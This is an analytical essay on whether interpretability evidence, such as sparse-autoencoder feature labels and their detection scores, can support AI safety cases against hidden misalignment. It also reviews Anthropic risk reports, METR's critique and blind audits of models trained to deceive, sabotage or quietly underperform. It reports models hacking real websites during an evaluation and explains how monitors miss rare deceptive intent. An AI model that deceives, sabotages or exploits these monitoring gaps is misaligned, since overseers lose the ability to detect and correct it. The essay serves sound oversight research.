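Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on two newer models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. It first claims that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The commentary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls this the central claim because many of the others treat the lack of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little of it. That inference works only if misalignment would probably have been visible.

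In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would have noticed. He points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only from a later review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI. This was a failure of monitoring, not interpretability, but a search for dangerous features raises the same question about what it would miss.

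The August report, in a definition Mowshowitz quotes, calls misalignment a "latent property" of a computation, which need not be observable. Whether a computation is misaligned depends on what a reasonable person would think of it if they fully understood it, perhaps through interpretability tools that do not exist yet. Misalignment is therefore a construct in the sense Cronbach and Meehl used in psychology, because researchers have no accepted criterion for it.

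In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

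The argument that a model is too limited to cause harm gets weaker as models become more capable. Developers will then need stronger evidence about their models' goals, and interpretability is an obvious place to look for it.

### Proposals that depend on labels

Some proposals would give interpretability much more weight than it has now. Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), published on an Anthropic blog, considers models with sophisticated strategic abilities. (ASL-4 is one of the AI Safety Levels in Anthropic's policy.) One sketch relies on mechanistic interpretability and singles out features of high and medium concern. Grosse wrote that none of the sketches fully addresses the risk of sabotage.

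The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also develops safety-case sketches and publishes them where it can. *Safety cases at AISI* reports that the institute has started work on evaluations based on interpretability with Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

If a safety case relies on a list of features of concern, the developer has to decide which features to include. A large SAE has millions of features, too many for people to read through, so the developer would have to search the generated labels and use scores to decide which labels to trust. Today's safety arguments don't use these scores, but the scores would then determine which features the monitor tracks.

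### From a score to the absence of an intention

Suppose a developer claims that no feature representing intent to deceive was active while a model carried out a set of tasks. The developer has found a feature with the label "intent to deceive", which has a detection score of 0.90, and the feature stayed at zero throughout. Getting from the score to a conclusion about the model takes five inferences:

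1. **From score to label.** The high score means that the label correctly describes what activates the feature.
2. **From label to intention.** The feature responds to the model's own intention to deceive, and not to deception as a subject.
3. **From silence to absence.** If the model had intended to deceive, this feature would have been active.
4. **From one feature to the whole model.** The model has no other way of representing such an intention.
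5. **From the tests to deployment.** The model will not form the intention in situations that the tests did not cover.

The usual tests of explanations give little evidence about whether a feature's label describes the model's own intentions, because they use passages from web pages, books and code that people wrote. A character in one of these passages may intend to deceive, but the model is only reading. A feature for stories about liars could therefore get an excellent detection score with the label "intent to deceive". To distinguish it from a feature for the model's own intent, a researcher needs transcripts in which the model itself deceives someone, and others in which it writes about deception without deceiving anyone, for example in a crime story.

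Most evidence about features doesn't show that a concept is absent when its feature is inactive. Templeton and colleagues set out to show that when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the bridge is in the text. A claim of absence requires evidence of the converse, that the feature is active whenever the bridge is in the text. A feature that responds only to mentions of postcards of the bridge would meet the first condition but fail the second.

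### Unreliable scores

Low reliability weakens the inference from score to label. Features with high scores have on average been lucky, so their scores tend to fall when someone repeats the test. The expected score on a repeat is

expected score = average + R × (observed score − average)

where R is the reliability. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, detection scores on Pythia averaged about 0.62, and their reliability across draws was 0.18. A feature that scored 0.75 on one draw would be expected to score 0.62 + 0.18 × 0.13, or about 0.64, on the next. Most of its lead over the average feature would disappear.

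Reliability also affects which features the developer monitors. A feature that gets onto the list by luck produces false alarms, which someone will probably notice. But if one unlucky draw keeps a real deception feature off the list, nobody will notice, and the claim that deception is absent will look stronger than it is.

### Method variance and the illusion of three witnesses

A developer may reply that the detection, fuzzing and simulation scores all support the label. Their agreement is stronger evidence if their errors are independent.

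As an illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance before any testing that the label is right, so the odds are 1 to 9. Each metric passes 90% of correct labels and 10% of incorrect ones, which means a pass favours the label by 9 to 1. All three metrics pass it. If their errors are independent, the evidence multiplies:

(1/9) × 9 × 9 × 9 = 81

The odds are now 81 to 1 in favour of the label, a probability of 99%. But if the three metrics all repeat the same measurement, only the first pass counts, so the odds are (1/9) × 9 = 1 and the probability is 50%.

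Real metrics will usually be somewhere in between. Suppose that for a share s of labels, one common influence decides all three results, such as a gap in the scorer's knowledge. For the remaining labels, the metrics make independent errors. The combined evidence then favours the label by

[0.9s + 0.729(1 − s)] / [0.1s + 0.001(1 − s)] to 1

| Share of labels with a common influence | Combined evidence | Probability that the label is right |
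|---|---|---|
| 0% | 729 to 1 | 99% |
| 10% | 68 to 1 | 88% |
| 20% | 37 to 1 | 80% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 64% |
| 100% | 9 to 1 | 50% |

Three independent metrics would all pass a wrong label only once in a thousand times. If the metrics are even slightly dependent, their occasional shared mistakes soon become the main way for a wrong label to get through.

In this model, s is also the correlation between two metrics among labels that are all correct, or all incorrect. The published correlation of 0.75 between simulation and fuzzing isn't an estimate of s, because it includes legitimate agreement about which explanations are better. To estimate s, a researcher would need labels whose correctness is known, such as real explanations mixed with deliberately wrong but plausible ones, and would then count how often several metrics accept the same wrong label.

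### Poor discrimination and rare features

The next illustration takes the detection score of 0.90 at face value. A scorer using the label accepts 90% of passages that activate the feature (its sensitivity) and rejects 90% of those that don't (its specificity). The feature is active in 0.1% of passages. In a million passages:

| | Fits the label | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active (1,000) | 900 | 100 |
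| Feature inactive (999,000) | 99,900 | 899,100 |

The label flags 100,800 passages, and the feature is active in 900 of them, or 0.9%.

For the claim about deception, this means the feature would be inactive on more than 99% of the passages that the scorer labels as intent to deceive. The scorer may have mislabeled some of these passages. Others may be real examples that the feature misses because it covers only one narrow kind of deception. The detection score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so an inactive feature is very weak evidence that the model did not intend to deceive.

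For half of the flagged passages to activate the feature, the specificity would have to be about 99.91%. If a scorer makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen non-activating passages, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate for such passages is about 3/n. Establishing specificity this high would therefore take more than 3,300 of these passages without an error, but detection tests commonly use 100 or fewer.

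The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the feature is active. If 0.1% of the model's outputs are deceptive and the monitor has 90% sensitivity and specificity, fewer than one in a hundred alarms will be for a deceptive output. The developer could correctly report that 99.99% of the outputs without an alarm were honest. But 99.9% of all outputs were honest, so that figure is high mainly because deception is rare.

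### Labels without a link to effects

Input-side scores predict the effects of interventions weakly at best, but this matters more for some safety claims than for others. A feature that is reliably active whenever a model deceives would be useful for monitoring even if the feature has no effect on the model's behavior. The developer would still need evidence that the feature remains associated with deception after further training and in new situations, which is harder to provide without knowing why the two are associated.

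A claim about intent also needs causal evidence, because an intention is supposed to influence what a model does. A feature that merely registers deceptive text is not an intention. Causal evidence is even more important if the developer switches a feature off and claims to have removed the dangerous behaviour. The shuffled-decoder test showed that a developer could not tell from a detection score that an intervention on the feature had stopped working.

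### What a search of the features leaves out

When the label is correct, the score is reliable and the effect is known, the claim still covers only what the SAE represents. Even the fully trained Gemma SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison missed 15% of the variance in the model's activations. An intention could be in the missing variance, in another layer, or in a combination of features whose individual labels look harmless.

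SAEs are particularly likely to miss rare concepts. Chanin's SAEs lacked the capacity to represent many of the rarer features in the artificial data. An ordinary language model may seldom intend to deceive anyone, so an SAE trained on its typical activations is unlikely to learn a feature for that intention. If so, the concept most important to a safety case is among those least likely to have a feature.

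The choice of situations to study also matters, as Anthropic acknowledged about its investigation of Opus 4.6. If a goal is inactive in all of them, better explanation scores will not help reveal it, because the relevant feature will also be inactive, even though its label is correct.

### Relying on blind audits instead

One reply to these problems is that a safety case does not need valid explanation scores. Researchers can plant a flaw in a model, give the model to investigators who don't know what the flaw is, and see whether they find it. Success would show that the investigation works, whatever the scores measure. The employer in Cronbach and Meehl's example, who only wants to predict job performance, is in a similar position.

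Anthropic supports its case for Opus 4.6 with four exercises of this general kind:

- Human investigators examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to be subtly misaligned, and traced the cause of its behaviour. This was the only exercise in which the researchers had worked hard to make the flaw difficult to discover.
- Automated agents examined versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 with instructions to behave oddly. The agents found the odd behaviour in 7 out of 10 cases without human help. One of the three misses was a model that passively held back on research, which is among the risks that the report considers.
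- An automated audit rated four misaligned variants of Claude Sonnet 4 as less well aligned than their normal counterparts. A brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four variants, but it also found milder problems in all four of the normal models, because of how the researchers had trained them.
- A person working with an automated agent identified all three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, without flagging two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

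These results are stronger evidence for a safety case than a high explanation score, because they measure whether investigators find a dangerous model. They also include negative controls. But the samples are small. A success rate of 7 out of 10 has a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%, and 3 out of 3 has one of about 29% to 100%. With only two harmless models and no false alarms, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 84%.

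The exercises also test whole investigations, so their results don't show whether, or how much, interpretability helped. At least two of the four relied on automated audits of behaviour. To measure what interpretability contributes, researchers would have to give every team the same models, time limit and other tools, but give only some teams the interpretability tools. They could also give some teams correct labels and others shuffled ones. If both groups did equally well, the correct labels would not have been helping.

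Planted flaws may also differ from those that arise by accident. Anthropic points out that the models in its exercises were weaker than its most capable ones, which are the most likely to evade detection, and that it has not fully repeated the tests on newer models. Safety researchers can only check an audit against flaws that somebody already knew how to create, so it remains unclear whether success with planted flaws predicts success with real ones.

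### Adding imperfect evidence to behavioural tests

Another reply is that a safety case can use weak evidence as long as it doesn't treat it as proof. Suppose a model has passed its behavioural tests, and there is still a 2% chance that it has a hidden dangerous goal. An interpretability search that would find such a goal 60% of the time, and never reports one that isn't there, finds nothing. The chance falls to

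(0.02 × 0.4) / (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98) = 0.8%

This reduction is useful even though the method misses 40% of dangerous models, so discarding the evidence would make the assessment worse.

Interpretability may be especially valuable because it works so differently from behavioural testing, and Campbell and Fiske wanted a second method to differ from the first. If a model recognises a test and changes its answers, its internal activity may still reveal why. Detection and fuzzing scores from the same scorer are much less independent of each other.

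The weak point in the calculation is the 60% figure. It has to be the success rate for dangerous models that have already passed the behavioural tests, and these are probably harder to catch than dangerous models in general. If a goal becomes active only in unusual situations, and the interpretability researchers use transcripts from the same scenarios as the behavioural tests, both methods will miss it for the same reason. At a 10% success rate, the search would reduce the risk only from 2% to 1.8%.

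The reply therefore justifies including the evidence but doesn't establish how much weight to give it. A developer who wants the larger reduction has to show that the search finds flaws that behavioural tests miss, for example by running it on planted flaws that got past those tests.

### What a reviewer should ask for

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field is not ready for much of the auditing that people now propose. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. For interpretability evidence, a reviewer could start to change this with specific requests:

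1. **The exact claim.** "None of these 40 features exceeded this threshold on these 20,000 transcripts" is something a reviewer can check, while "the model showed no deceptive intent" is not. The scope of each test matters as well. In April 2026, Anthropic corrected a risk report to clarify that its red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard, had covered one key component of a monitoring system and not the whole system.
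2. **The case without interpretability.** The developer should state its conclusion with and without this evidence. If the two are the same, the reviewer can spend less time on the scores.
3. **How the developer chose the features.** This includes the search terms, the number of candidates and the features it rejected. The reviewer should also see each label's scores on repeated tests, with shuffled explanations and with rules that ignore the explanation.
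4. **Results at realistic frequencies.** A balanced accuracy should come with the feature's frequency and the share of flagged passages that activate it.
5. **Activity during known deception.** The developer should show how often the features are active when a model is deceiving someone, and how often they are active when it honestly writes about deception.
6. **Shared mistakes.** If the case cites several metrics, the developer should report how often they accept the same wrong label, and whether they share a scorer or passages.
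7. **Effects, where the claim depends on them.** Claims about intent or about switching features off need interventions at a stated strength, with random directions as a control.
8. **Gaps in coverage.** The developer should list the layers it searched, the variance its SAEs fail to capture, the share of features without a trusted label and the kinds of situation it did not test.
9. **Blind audits with and without the tools.** The results should include every miss, every false alarm and the number of sound models among those tested.
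10. **Access to the underlying data.** Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review, though it made no redactions. For an earlier review of a report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also used its own measurements of the model. A reviewer of interpretability evidence needs at least the stored activations, the explanations and the test passages, and should be able to choose new passages and rerun the scores on them.
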